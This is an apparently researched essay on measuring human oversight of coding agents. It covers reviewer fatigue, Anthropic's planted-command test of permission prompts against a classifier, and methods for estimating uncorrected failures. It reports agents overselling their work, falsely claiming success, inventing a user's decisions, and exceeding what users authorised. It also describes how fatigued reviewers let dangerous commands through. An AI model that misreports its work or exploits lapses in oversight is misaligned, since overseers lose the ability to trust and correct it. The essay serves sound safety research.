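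Most of these late requirements were refinements, and only 10.7% contradicted what the user had said before. They are also common. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) examined 34 tasks that developers had spread over several sessions, and found substantial changes to the requirements in 33 of the 40 later sessions. Late corrections probably take a lot of work for the same reason late requirements do, since the agent may have already built a lot on top of its mistake.

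The number of deleted lines is still only a rough guide to the time and effort a correction takes. An agent can delete fifty lines in a second, but a person then has to check what replaces them. In 2025, METR estimated how long a person would need to finish agents' work in two large software projects. None of the 15 pieces of work was ready to use, and the estimated repair time was 42 minutes on average, or 26 minutes for the four that had passed the tests. These are rough guesses about an old model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but they suggest that fixing a fault discovered at the end can easily take ten times as long as giving a quick reminder.

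Someone other than the developer may spend the time and effort to correct an agent's work. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records from 718 firms to compare those that had adopted coding agents with those that hadn't yet. After adoption, developers produced more code, but colleagues took longer to review it, wrote more comments and sent a larger share back for revision. The developer's session log doesn't include any of that review time.

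### A weighted burden

We can combine the number of corrections with their cost by grouping them into types and adding up the minutes:

weighted burden = n₁m₁ + n₂m₂ + n₃m₃ + …

Here *n* is the number of corrections of a given type, and *m* is the average number of minutes each one takes. For the librarian, this gives 3 × 5 + 2 × 2.5 = 20 minutes, not counting the time needed to resume other work.

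The weighting can reverse a ranking. Suppose two invented agents, X and Y, do the same ten tasks:

| Type of correction | Minutes each | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder of a rule | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| Misread request, caught early | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Finished work that has to be redone | 20 | 1 | 4 |
| Plain count | | 15 | 9 |
| Weighted burden | | 54 min | 99 min |

Y needs 40% fewer corrections but takes almost twice as much of the person's time, because the person finds its mistakes after it has built something.

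This ranking depends on the minutes being roughly right. The two agents would tie at 39 if redoing finished work took only five minutes. They would also tie if recovering from each correction took another 7.5 minutes, since X interrupts more often. Neither seems likely here, though recovery might take nearly that much longer when an agent interrupts difficult work.

The minutes per correction could come from screen recordings of a few dozen corrections of each type, and the number of corrections from a much larger set of logs. Timing each agent separately would be best, because an agent that explains its changes clearly leaves the person less to work out. The type that takes longest to correct needs the most data, because just four of those corrections account for 80 of Y's 99 minutes, and one more or one fewer would change Y's total by about a fifth.

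A study of developers by Kumar and colleagues gives another reason not to rely on a plain count. Developers who handed over an issue in small parts used 11 prompts per issue and succeeded on 83% of issues, while those who handed over the whole issue at once used 7 prompts and succeeded on 38%. The developers chose their own approach, so the difference may partly reflect the developers or the issues. But many small exchanges can be a sensible way to avoid a few that take a lot of time and effort.

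Mental effort should be reported separately from time. Multiplying minutes by a NASA-TLX workload score would assume that ten minutes at a score of 80 are as bad as twenty minutes at 40, and nobody has shown that.

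## How fatigue and habit let failures through

The librarian corrected the first two violations of instruction B (run the tests before reporting success) but missed the last two, at turns 15 and 19. The librarian may have been tired, used to the agent's confident reports, or busy with the catalogue. The *detection rate* is the share of the agent's violations that the person notices. *Oversight fatigue* is the decline in that rate as the person keeps checking, caused by tiredness, habit or trust. Psychologists have studied four causes of this decline, and a remedy for one may not help much with another.

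### Sensitivity and response bias

*Signal detection theory* separates two reasons a reviewer might let a fault through: the fault aroused little suspicion, or the reviewer's threshold for objecting was high. In this model, each of the agent's actions arouses some degree of suspicion, and the reviewer objects when it passes the threshold. Faulty actions arouse more suspicion on average, but some look fine, and some sound actions look odd.

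*Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance in standard deviations between a reviewer's average suspicion of faulty actions and their average suspicion of sound ones. *Response bias*, written *c*, is how far the reviewer's threshold for objecting lies above the midpoint between those averages, so a reviewer with a high *c* seldom objects.

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

*H* is the share of faulty actions the reviewer objects to, and *F*, the *false alarm rate*, is the share of sound actions they object to. The function z converts a share into standard deviations from the mean of a normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The table shows an invented reviewer in four states. The last column assumes that 10 of every 100 actions are faulty.

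| State of the reviewer | Faults caught | False alarms | d′ | c | Objections per 100 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 | 23 |
| More reluctant to object | 50% | 2% | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Less able to tell faulty from sound | 69% | 31% | 1 | 0 | 35 |
| Not looking half the time | 42% | 8% | 1.2 | 0.8 | 11 |

Reduced sensitivity, greater reluctance to object and not looking all let more faults through, but reduced sensitivity raises the number of objections, while the other two lower it. A reviewer who looks away half the time seems less sensitive and more reluctant, even though neither has changed while they are looking. Habit and the rarity of faults mainly make people more reluctant or stop them looking. Tiredness may also reduce sensitivity, but researchers have disagreed about that for sixty years.

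### Attention that falls during long watching

In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth wanted to find out how long airborne radar operators should work. In his test, which Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, people watched a pointer that moved one step every second and reported when it skipped a step, which happened only 12 times in 20 minutes. They missed many more skips after the first half hour, a decline called the *vigilance decrement*. A half-hour break restored their performance completely.

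*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, compares results from three laboratories. Over sessions of up to two hours, the detection rate fell from about 85% to 75% in one laboratory and from around 70% to just above 50% in the other two.

Researchers disagree about why people miss more signals the longer they watch. In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory concluded that people became more reluctant to report a signal, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor concluded that they became less sensitive. A 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions found that sensitivity usually fell, especially in some tasks where events came quickly. Thomson and colleagues objected in 2016 that many of these tasks are so easy that people hardly ever raise a false alarm. When people become more reluctant to report signals in such a task, their hits fall but their false alarms can barely fall, which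 looks like a loss of sensitivity.

To test this, Thomson and colleagues asked people to spot words for four-legged animals and included some words for other animals, which produced more false alarms. On those harder items, people became more reluctant to report a target but no less sensitive. Critics replied that the argument ignored much of the earlier evidence. Jerison and Pickett had suggested a third possibility in 1963, that people stop attending to the display for stretches, and some recent analyses have found evidence of such lapses. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026) again favour reluctance as the explanation in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*.

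Watching an agent's commands scroll past for an hour is more like the clock test than answering permission prompts is, because a prompt requires a response. If the decline comes mostly from reluctance or lapses in attention, a tired user could still recognise a fault when someone points it out.

### Warnings that people stop reading

*Habituation* is a weaker response to something a person has met many times. *Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) measured brain activity and eye movements over a five-day working week, and also included a three-week field experiment. Users heeded permission warnings much less by the end of the three weeks, but the decline was smaller for warnings whose appearance kept changing. According to *Paying Attention to Notifications* (BYU Marriott School of Business, 2018), slight changes in appearance led people to heed warnings 20%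 more of the time.

Habituation differs from tiredness because it is tied to a particular kind of message. But it also spreads to similar messages, so people who have seen many ordinary notifications pay less attention to a security warning that looks like them, even if they have never seen that warning before. *Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues) describes an experiment that tested for habituation by repeating a pop-up many times and then measuring whether people noticed when its text changed. A fall in approval time alone would be weaker evidence, since people also get faster at reading familiar text.

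Users seem likely to become habituated to agents' permission prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts. They also sometimes skipped checks under time pressure, so a run of quick approvals can result from a deadline as well as habit.

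### Rare faults

People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it rarely appears, which researchers call the *prevalence effect*. In an experiment modelled on airport baggage screening, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did.

In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff argued that many people who missed rare targets had seen them but answered too fast. In their experiment, twenty people looked for tools among pictures of toys, birds and other objects. Half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

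| Share of images with a tool | Missed, no second chance | Missed, with a second chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

With a second chance, the remaining rise from 4% to 10% was not statistically significant, although a real rise could easily go undetected with ten people per group.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) supports a broader effect, based on 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, by 1.8 standard deviations, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. The true shift is probably smaller, because small studies reported the largest shifts. The shift was also larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right, perhaps because they kept hearing that there was nothing there.

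People miss extremely rare targets even more often. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, assessed performance across millions of searches in a baggage-screening game. Players spotted only 27% of the illegal items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, compared with 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

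The effect makes a better agent harder to supervise, but not necessarily more dangerous. If a reviewer's miss rates match those in the 2005 experiment, reducing an agent's faults from 50 to one per 100 actions reduces the faults that get through from 3.5 to 0.3 per 100 actions. The user is much better off, even though the reviewer catches a smaller share of the faults. The exception is an agent whose rare faults are also its worst. A second chance helps if the user has approved an edit to a file with a backup, but not if the agent has already sent an e-mail.

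### Reliance on a machine that is usually right

*Automation complacency* means checking an automatic system too little because it seems to be working well. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system checked for malfunctions. The system's reliability stayed at a constant high or low level for some participants and alternated between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

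After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing malfunctions it had missed than people whose system alternated in reliability. The constant group included people whose system was often wrong, so high reliability alone doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps the constant group settled into a routine that alternating reliability kept disrupting for the others.

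When monitoring was the only task, people detected malfunctions very efficiently, regardless of the system's reliability. This suggests that missed malfunctions may not come from laziness or overtrust, as the word "complacency" implies. A busy person may reasonably give less attention to the part of the job that a machine is handling.

It also shows a drawback of the free time that robotics researchers try to create. A developer who writes a report while an agent works is in the same position as the people steering by hand. The developer saves time but may notice fewer of the agent's mistakes than someone who only watches. However, someone who only watches is subject to the vigilance decrement.

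### What Anthropic found about human review

The most direct evidence about people supervising agents comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). In *auto mode*, a classifier program checks the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous, so the user sees far fewer permission prompts. Anthropic wanted to know whether this was safer than asking the user.

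Users approved 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic had reported earlier, but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented before starting work. They evidently can object when they have something to judge. The gap doesn't prove that they ignore permission prompts, because most commands are safe and deserve approval, whereas a plan can be safe and still not be what the user wants.

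Many users had also chosen to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 62% of users had switched off permission checks at some point or told Claude Code not to ask again about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

The approval rate can't show how many dangerous commands people let through, so Anthropic ran an experiment. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved it.

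Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, and its rate did not change with session length.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

Testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), barely more than the classifier alone, because a second check adds little when it misses most of the same commands as the first.

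The experiment can't separate sensitivity from response bias, because Anthropic didn't publish how often testers refused safe prompts. Suppose they refused 3% of safe prompts early on, as ordinary users do. If that rate stayed at 3%, the fall from 17% to 5% would mean the testers had almost lost the ability to tell dangerous commands from safe ones. If it fell to about 0.5%, greater reluctance to refuse anything would explain the whole decline.

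The 13.6% may not apply to everyone who uses an agent. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had no files or customers to protect. A developer whose own database was at risk would presumably read more carefully. But people who know someone is evaluating them may take more care than usual.

Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the results don't show whether a few people were careful throughout or everyone was careful occasionally. The decline over the session comes from comparing different testers, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest all along. Anthropic didn't say whether it chose the position of the planted command at random or how many testers were in the late group.

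Anthropic also had a product to justify, since it announced in the same article that auto mode would become the default on most of its plans. In the commentary *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) accepts that constant approvals won't make people safe, but asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

Anthropic also offered some evidence from real use. Among sessions its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and tasks, and a language model graded the harm. The experiment is better evidence that people miss dangerous commands, even if the exact rate would differ elsewhere.

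### Whether agents wear down their overseers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, make a broader claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument has four steps:

1. An agent's user has to do their own job and supervise the agent, which produces plans, commands and results faster than anyone can review them.
2. Under that load, people fall back on shortcuts. They accept a fluent explanation, or assume that code is right because it passes its tests.
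3. Someone who no longer does the work loses practice at it, and with it the knowledge they would need to spot a fault or take over. Bainbridge called this an "irony of automation" in 1983.
4. If developers train agents on users' approvals, careless approvals reward agents for work that is easy to approve. Such work gets even less scrutiny, and the problem feeds itself.

The first two steps fit what developers report. The evidence for the third step comes from studies of other automation and early research on chatbots, and the step requires months of use rather than an hour of prompts. Mitchell and colleagues call the fourth step a potential loop and present no measurements of an agent going through it.

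One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns something to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. These are reasons to expect slow adaptation, but they don't show that people will fail to adapt.

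*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that experienced Claude Code users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. A more hopeful reading is that they may have moved from approving each step to stepping in when something looks wrong.

Both accounts could be right about different things. More interruptions suggest that experienced users are still paying attention, but not that they notice a larger share of the faults. They might catch the agent going in the wrong direction and miss a dangerous command that takes half a second to run. Settling the question would require planting similar faults in sessions with new and experienced users, then testing the same people again after several months.

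### How needless corrections could let serious faults through

These findings suggest a second cost of correction burden, beyond the minutes it takes. Each prompt for a harmless command, and each repeat of a rule the agent should have remembered, uses attention that a serious fault may need later. The librarian had answered most of their 40 prompts and made five corrections before they missed the untested features. Researchers have shown only parts of this chain for agents:

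| Step | Evidence from people using agents |
|---|---|
| Agents ask for many approvals that change nothing | Shown in ordinary use |
| People refuse fewer dangerous commands after many prompts | Shown in one experiment with paid testers |
| The earlier prompts cause that decline | Inferred from research on warnings and vigilance |
| Repeated corrections have the same effect as prompts | Untested |
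| Missed faults cause damage | Found in users' reports |
| Months of supervision wear down skill | Inferred mainly from other automation |

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking first, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. Some reports involved both. People are more likely to report a loss than a session without problems, so these counts don't measure how often damage occurs.

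The inference from prompts to corrections is the most doubtful. To correct an agent, a person has to find a fault and explain it, which is tiring but not automatic. Doing so also reminds them that the agent makes mistakes, and research on the prevalence effect suggests that people who expect more faults will find more. A few justified corrections could therefore make someone more alert, whereas a person who gets fifty prompts for safe commands learns that prompts don't matter.

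Correcting the same fault repeatedly could make a person more or less likely to notice other faults. After the third edit to a migration file, a librarian supervising the agent might watch all its work more closely, or might watch only the migration files and stop thinking about the tests. An experiment could test this by giving two groups the same number of turns, adding repeated faults for one group, and planting the same unrelated fault near the end for both.

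### Remedies tested on people

An agent can ask for approval less often if its commands are approved automatically when they run in a *sandbox*, an isolated area where they can't affect anything outside. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites Anthropic's report that this cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. It works only if the sandbox's limits are set correctly. Telling the agent never to ask again also cuts prompts, but it lets more commands run without any check.

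Reducing the number of prompts may not be enough to stop most dangerous commands. Suppose a session has 100 prompts, one of which is dangerous and equally likely to come at any point. If people refuse 17% of dangerous commands among the first 50 prompts and 5% among the last 50, they will stop the dangerous one 11% of the time. Removing 84 of the safe prompts would raise that to 17%, but people would still approve about five in six dangerous commands. The benefit could be larger, because one prompt in 16 would be dangerous instead of one in 100, and people might take each prompt more seriously.

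Half an hour's rest restored performance in Mackworth's test. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, 30-second interruptions every five minutes also greatly reduced the decline in performance. Asking people to be more careful is less reliable. A phone call urging Mackworth's participants to try harder improved their detection sharply, but warning them in advance about a dangerous period did not. Nobody has shown that breaks help people supervising agents, and a break probably does little for habituation, since the same prompts return afterwards.

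In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students search for a letter that appeared in 10% of images. Adding 50 images that contained the letter, and pointing it out afterwards, helped the students find it in the other images. In a second experiment with two different letters, the benefit for each letter depended on how often the added images contained it. Planting faults in migration files might therefore do little to help the librarian notice missing tests.

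Planted faults also take up reviewers' attention, and other checks may work just as well. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted faults did not improve detection over having two people screen each image. Several more obvious remedies for the prevalence effect have failed, including making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of an image they hadn't looked at.

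A person could review only the actions that are serious or hard to undo, preferably in related groups. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this along with breaks, rotation and planted faults. The 39% rejection rate for plans is encouraging, but it doesn't show that people catch the dangerous ones. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) uses a more suitable test, which compares approval of every action, rules written by the user, and automated review by how much overreach each one blocks and how much of the person's time it takes.

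Anthropic still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems. For other work, the person depends on whatever filter sorts the actions, because they never see a serious action that it marks as routine. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where Claude had exceeded what the user had authorised, Anthropic's classifier let 17% through.

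## Estimating the failures that nobody corrected

If people mention every violation they notice, then:

corrections = violations × detection rate

Suppose an agent commits 100 violations in each of two months, and its users' detection rate falls from 17% to 5%, as the refusal rate did in Anthropic's experiment with planted commands. Corrections fall by 71%, from 17 to five, although the agent hasn't changed. Even if the agent had committed 300 violations in the second month, its users would have made only 15 corrections, so it would still seem to have improved slightly.

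We estimate the number of violations by dividing the number of corrections by the detection rate. The librarian noticed 5 of 7 violations, or 71%, and 5 / 0.71 = 7. But this rate gives wrong estimates for the individual instructions. The librarian noticed all three violations of instruction A (leave the migration files alone) and two of the four violations of instruction B (run the tests before reporting success), but dividing by 71% gives 4.2 violations of A and 2.8 of B. The rate also fell during the session, from four out of four in the first ten turns to one out of three in the next ten. A detection rate is therefore only safe to use for the kind of violation, and the part of the session, for which someone measured it.

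### How many failures users don't mention

*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used a language model to label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The model found a failure in 63% of them. In 79% of those, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. The failure was visible in 12% and partly visible in 9%. When the user gave no sign, they had often left, accepted a confident wrong answer, or received a plausible response to a slightly different request.

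We can't use these figures as a detection rate for agents. In 63% of the conversations the user sent only one message, so they had no chance to complain. In longer conversations, the invisible share was 50%. Some users may also have noticed the failure and left without mentioning it. The labels are uncertain too. Two models agreed on 94% of the conversations, but both worked from the same short report of warning signs, so they could easily have made the same mistakes.

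Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the single-message requests to four newer models. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were still invisible. No user responded to the new answers, so this is good evidence that models fail less often, but not that people still miss most failures.

Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can often run the result and see it break. The detection rate may be lower in other fields.

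Agents also make their failures harder to notice by reporting success. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Transluce, 2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions from SWE-chat and Transluce's own staff. It found severe overselling, meaning seriously misleading claims about the work, in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions. In one case, an agent tried to ask the user 16 questions, but a broken tool returned only blank answers. The agent invented the user's decisions and saved them in a file for other agents to follow.

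The 1.8% includes only cases that were blatant or had serious consequences, such as untested code going live. Transluce also designed its method to avoid false alarms, so milder overselling is presumably more common.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured how often agents falsely claimed success in tests where software could check the outcome. In parts of one benchmark, tau2-bench, agents claimed success in 45% to 48% of their failures. The figure was 3% in its telecom tasks, where the user also takes some of the steps, perhaps because this makes it harder to claim success falsely. In AppWorld, another benchmark, coding agents that explicitly stated whether they had finished claimed success in 75.8% of their failures. A user who reads only the agent's closing report would have little chance of noticing these failures. In SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues also found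 that agents rarely signalled uncertainty and that users typically caught errors only by inspecting the work.

### Planting known faults

One way to estimate the detection rate is to plant harmless faults and count how many people catch. Airports have done this for decades with baggage screeners, because real weapons almost never appear. The software adds pictures of guns, knives and bombs to X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener reports them. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes the US aviation regulator's plans to introduce this system, called *threat image projection*.

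In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1,199,838 planted images shown to 728 screeners at one airport over four years. The software added an image to 2.9% of bags. The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items, and screeners found 79% of those, a smaller share than of the planted images. Screeners who did well on the planted images also tended to do well on the real items. Planted images are therefore useful for comparing people or periods, but they overstate how much people catch.

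That error carries over to the estimate of violations. Suppose screeners catch 90% of planted items and 79 of 100 real ones. Dividing 79 by 0.9 gives an estimate of 88 real items, so the estimate would leave out 12 of the 21 that the screeners missed.

Some planted images are probably too easy to spot because they look artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated a sample of 600 images and judged that 34% contained a visual flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem was more common when the software placed the weapon among loose items in a tray (65%) than in a bag (8%).

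For a coding agent, the software could add a false claim that the tests had passed, or display an edit to a migration file without making it. Once the user had objected or moved on, the software would reveal the fault and remove it. Faults copied from real logs should be more realistic than invented ones, though faults that people have already found may be easier to notice than those they haven't.

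The number of planted faults determines how precise the estimate is. The table assumes that users catch 40% of them and correct 30 real faults of the same kind.

| Faults planted | Faults caught | Detection rate (95% range) | Estimated real violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 40% (28% to 54%) | 75 (56 to 109) |
| 200 | 80 | 40% (33% to 47%) | 75 (64 to 90) |

These ranges assume that the planted faults are as hard to notice as real ones and that each goes to a different person. If ten people each see five faults, the true range is wider, because one careful person may catch all five. The ranges also leave out chance variation in the 30 corrections. Anthropic planted one command for each of 1,053 testers, which gives a fairly narrow range of 12% to 16% around the overall refusal rate of 13.6%.

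Measuring each person's detection rate takes many more planted faults per person than measuring the group's average. Buser and colleagues found that each screener had to see about 100 planted images before the scores reached a *reliability* of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. By the formula they used, five images per screener would give a reliability of only 0.10. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for someone, and reaching that level took 214 images on average. A company that planted five faults for each of its developers could estimate their average detection rate, but a ranking of the developers would mostly reflect chance.

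Planted faults can also show when detection declines. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, describes a study in which the share of planted items that busy screeners detected dropped by 2% after ten minutes, then fell increasingly fast as the shift went on.

This method makes users spend time investigating faults that don't exist. They may also stop believing the agent's honest reports and start dismissing alarming actions as tests. Buser and colleagues warn of a similar problem at airports, where a screener who sees weapons only in planted images may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no planted image.

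Planting faults can also change the rate it is meant to measure. People who know that some faults are planted may look harder, and more frequent faults make people more willing to object. The measured rate may then be higher than the rate in ordinary sessions.

Planting faults seems fair only if users have agreed to it in advance, without knowing when the faults will appear. The software should prevent anything harmful from running and reveal each fault before anyone relies on it. That rules out planting a false dose in a medical summary that a doctor might act on immediately. Users should also know what their employer will do with the results, since some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores.

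### Auditing a random sample of sessions

In an audit, an auditor looks for real faults after the session, so nobody has to deceive the user. The auditor picks sessions at random, including those with no corrections, and checks every turn in which a standing instruction applied. If the auditor finds 60 violations in 200 sessions and users had corrected 24 of those violations, the detection rate is 40%. The audit also gives the violation rate directly, which in this example is 0.3 per session.

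Software could audit the librarian's two instructions cheaply, because the log shows whether the agent edited a migration file and whether it ran the tests before reporting success. Transluce used a language model for a broader version of this check:

1. List each claim the agent made about its work.
2. Look for evidence in the log.
3. Flag the claim if the log contradicts it, or if the agent says it checked something that it never checked.
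4. Have a second model argue against each severe case before accepting it.

Omissions were harder to find than false claims, because the model had to check the whole session to establish that something was missing.

People still need to check a sample of the results. Advani tested five language models as judges of false success, using five prompting methods, and found them unreliable. Automated tests of the finished code aren't enough either, because METR (2025) found that work that passed them still wasn't ready to use.

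A log may also contain too little information to judge the agent's work directly, so Transluce sometimes had to judge it by how the user reacted. That makes sense when looking for misbehaviour, but it would be circular when estimating a detection rate. An auditor who relies on complaints will find mostly the faults that users complained about, and conclude that users notice nearly everything.

Auditors miss faults too. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) cites a review which found that software inspections catch 57% of defects on average. In the example above, the auditor found 36 violations that users had missed. If those were 57% of all the violations users missed, the full count of missed violations would be about 63, and the users' detection rate would be 28% instead of 40%.

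### Comparing two independent reviewers

*Capture-recapture* can estimate how many faults both the user and the auditor missed. Biologists developed the method to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and later catch a second batch. If most of the second batch have marks, the first batch must have included most of the population.

Suppose the librarian finds 5 violations, an auditor working separately finds 6, and 4 are the same. The librarian found 4 of the auditor's 6, which suggests a detection rate of 67%. Dividing the librarian's 5 violations by that rate gives the total:

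violations = 5 × 6 / 4 = 7.5

Together they found 5 + 6 − 4 = 7 different violations, so by this estimate they both missed about half a violation. The sample session actually contained seven.

This formula tends to be inaccurate with small numbers and fails if the reviewers found no faults in common. El-Emam and Laitenberger recommend Chapman's version, which adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end, giving 6 × 7 / 5 − 1 = 7.4. *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections* (Thelin, Petersson and Runeson, 2002) argues for reporting a range as well. A standard approximation gives roughly 7 to 9 here, but this range is valid only if the two reviewers are independent and every violation is equally easy to find.

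If some faults are hard for both reviewers to find, the estimate will be too low. El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated two inspectors reading code with 30 defects. In one set of simulations, each inspector had a 45% chance of finding an easy defect and a 5% chance of finding a hard one. The table shows the median error with Chapman's version.

| Hard defects among the 30 | Error in the estimated total |
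|---|---|
| 0 | −3% |
| 10 | −33% |
| 20 | −57% |

With 20 hard defects, the method estimates about 13 defects instead of 30. The two inspectors agree almost entirely on easy defects, which makes each of them look more thorough than they are.

The same thing could happen with agents if the user and the auditor both trust the agent's closing report. Both would miss the untested features, and their agreement on everything else would suggest that they had found nearly all the faults. The auditor should check the log rather than rely on the report. It also helps to judge each turn before reading the user's next message. An auditor who has already seen the user's complaint will find the same fault, which inflates the overlap and lowers the estimate.

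The estimate can also be too high. If the user looks only at the website and the auditor only at the code, they will find few of the same faults, even if together they miss very few. False reports also raise the estimate. If the auditor in the example had wrongly reported two more violations, the estimate would have risen from 7.5 to 10.

Software engineers began using capture-recapture for inspections in 1992. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) tested it in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, using documents with 15 to 29 known defects that six to eight NASA professionals each read separately. With fewer than four reviewers, no version was accurate enough to be useful, and the estimates were mostly too low. For four or five reviewers, they recommend a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. *Capture-recapture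 in software inspections after 10 years research*, by Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, found that most of the software engineering work had evaluated the method and that more experience of applying it was still needed.

An estimate from one user and one auditor is best treated as a rough minimum, but it is still better than assuming the user noticed every failure.

### Restating recurrence and time to stable compliance

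The recurrence rate is easy to adjust if the detection rate comes from the same period. After the first correction of each instruction, the librarian noticed three violations in nine opportunities, or 33%. Dividing that by the session's overall detection rate of 71% gives 47%, which is below the true rate of 56%. The overall detection rate is too high because it includes the violations that led to the first corrections, all of which the librarian noticed by definition. The librarian noticed three of the five later violations, or 60%, and dividing 33% by 60% gives the correct 56%.

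The adjusted rate should include the uncertainty in the share of faults that users catch. If the recurrence rate estimated from corrections alone is 10%, and users caught 20 of 50 planted faults, the adjusted rate is 25%, with a range of 19% to 36%.

This adjustment can't account for instructions whose violations all went unnoticed, because an instruction enters the recurrence rate only after its first correction. Audited sessions can cover these instructions if the auditor also reports violations per opportunity, counted from the moment the person gave the instruction.

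Time to stable compliance is harder to adjust, because dividing a time by a detection rate doesn't give a meaningful time. The problem is that a run of *k* opportunities without a complaint may not be a run of *k* obeyed opportunities. If the agent violates the rule with probability *p* and the user notices with probability *d*, the chance of no complaint at *k* opportunities in a row is:

(1 − *pd*)ᵏ

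Suppose the agent breaks the rule half the time and the user notices 40% of violations. The chance that five opportunities pass without a complaint is 0.8⁵, or 33%, while the chance that the agent obeys the rule all five times is 0.5⁵, or 3%.

A longer run without complaints can make up for some of the missed violations. Concluding with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about 19% takes 14 opportunities without a complaint if the user notices every violation, but 38 if the user notices 40% of them. Few sessions are long enough for that, so auditing a random sample of the sessions that appear to have settled makes more sense.

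In audited sessions, the clock should stop only after the auditor has confirmed that the agent obeyed at *k* opportunities in a row. A violation restarts the count whether or not the user noticed it. If the session ends before the count reaches *k*, its time is censored. For unaudited sessions, "time to last correction" is a more accurate name for the measure, and it should appear alongside the share of audited sessions that had really settled.

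## Comparing agents, and what a low correction count can hide

An audit can show how many violations one agent's users missed. Comparing two agents is harder, because people choose which agent to use, what to use it for and how closely to watch it.

Suppose developers give agent A small repairs and agent B changes to a live database, and they watch B more closely because its mistakes would be more serious. If both agents break rules ten times in every 100 turns, but the developers notice and correct 80% of B's violations and only 40% of A's, B will get eight corrections and A will get four. Comparing the agents on the same mix of tasks would remove some of this bias, but it can't adjust for attention, because a log doesn't record whether the developers were watching.

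Agents may also rank differently in one set of logs than in another. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (2026) found that real users mix types of task and switch between them, and that one public collection of sessions isn't representative of another.

Researchers can take these choices away from users by simulating the user, assigning agents at random during ordinary work, or having the same people use both agents.

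### Tests with simulated users

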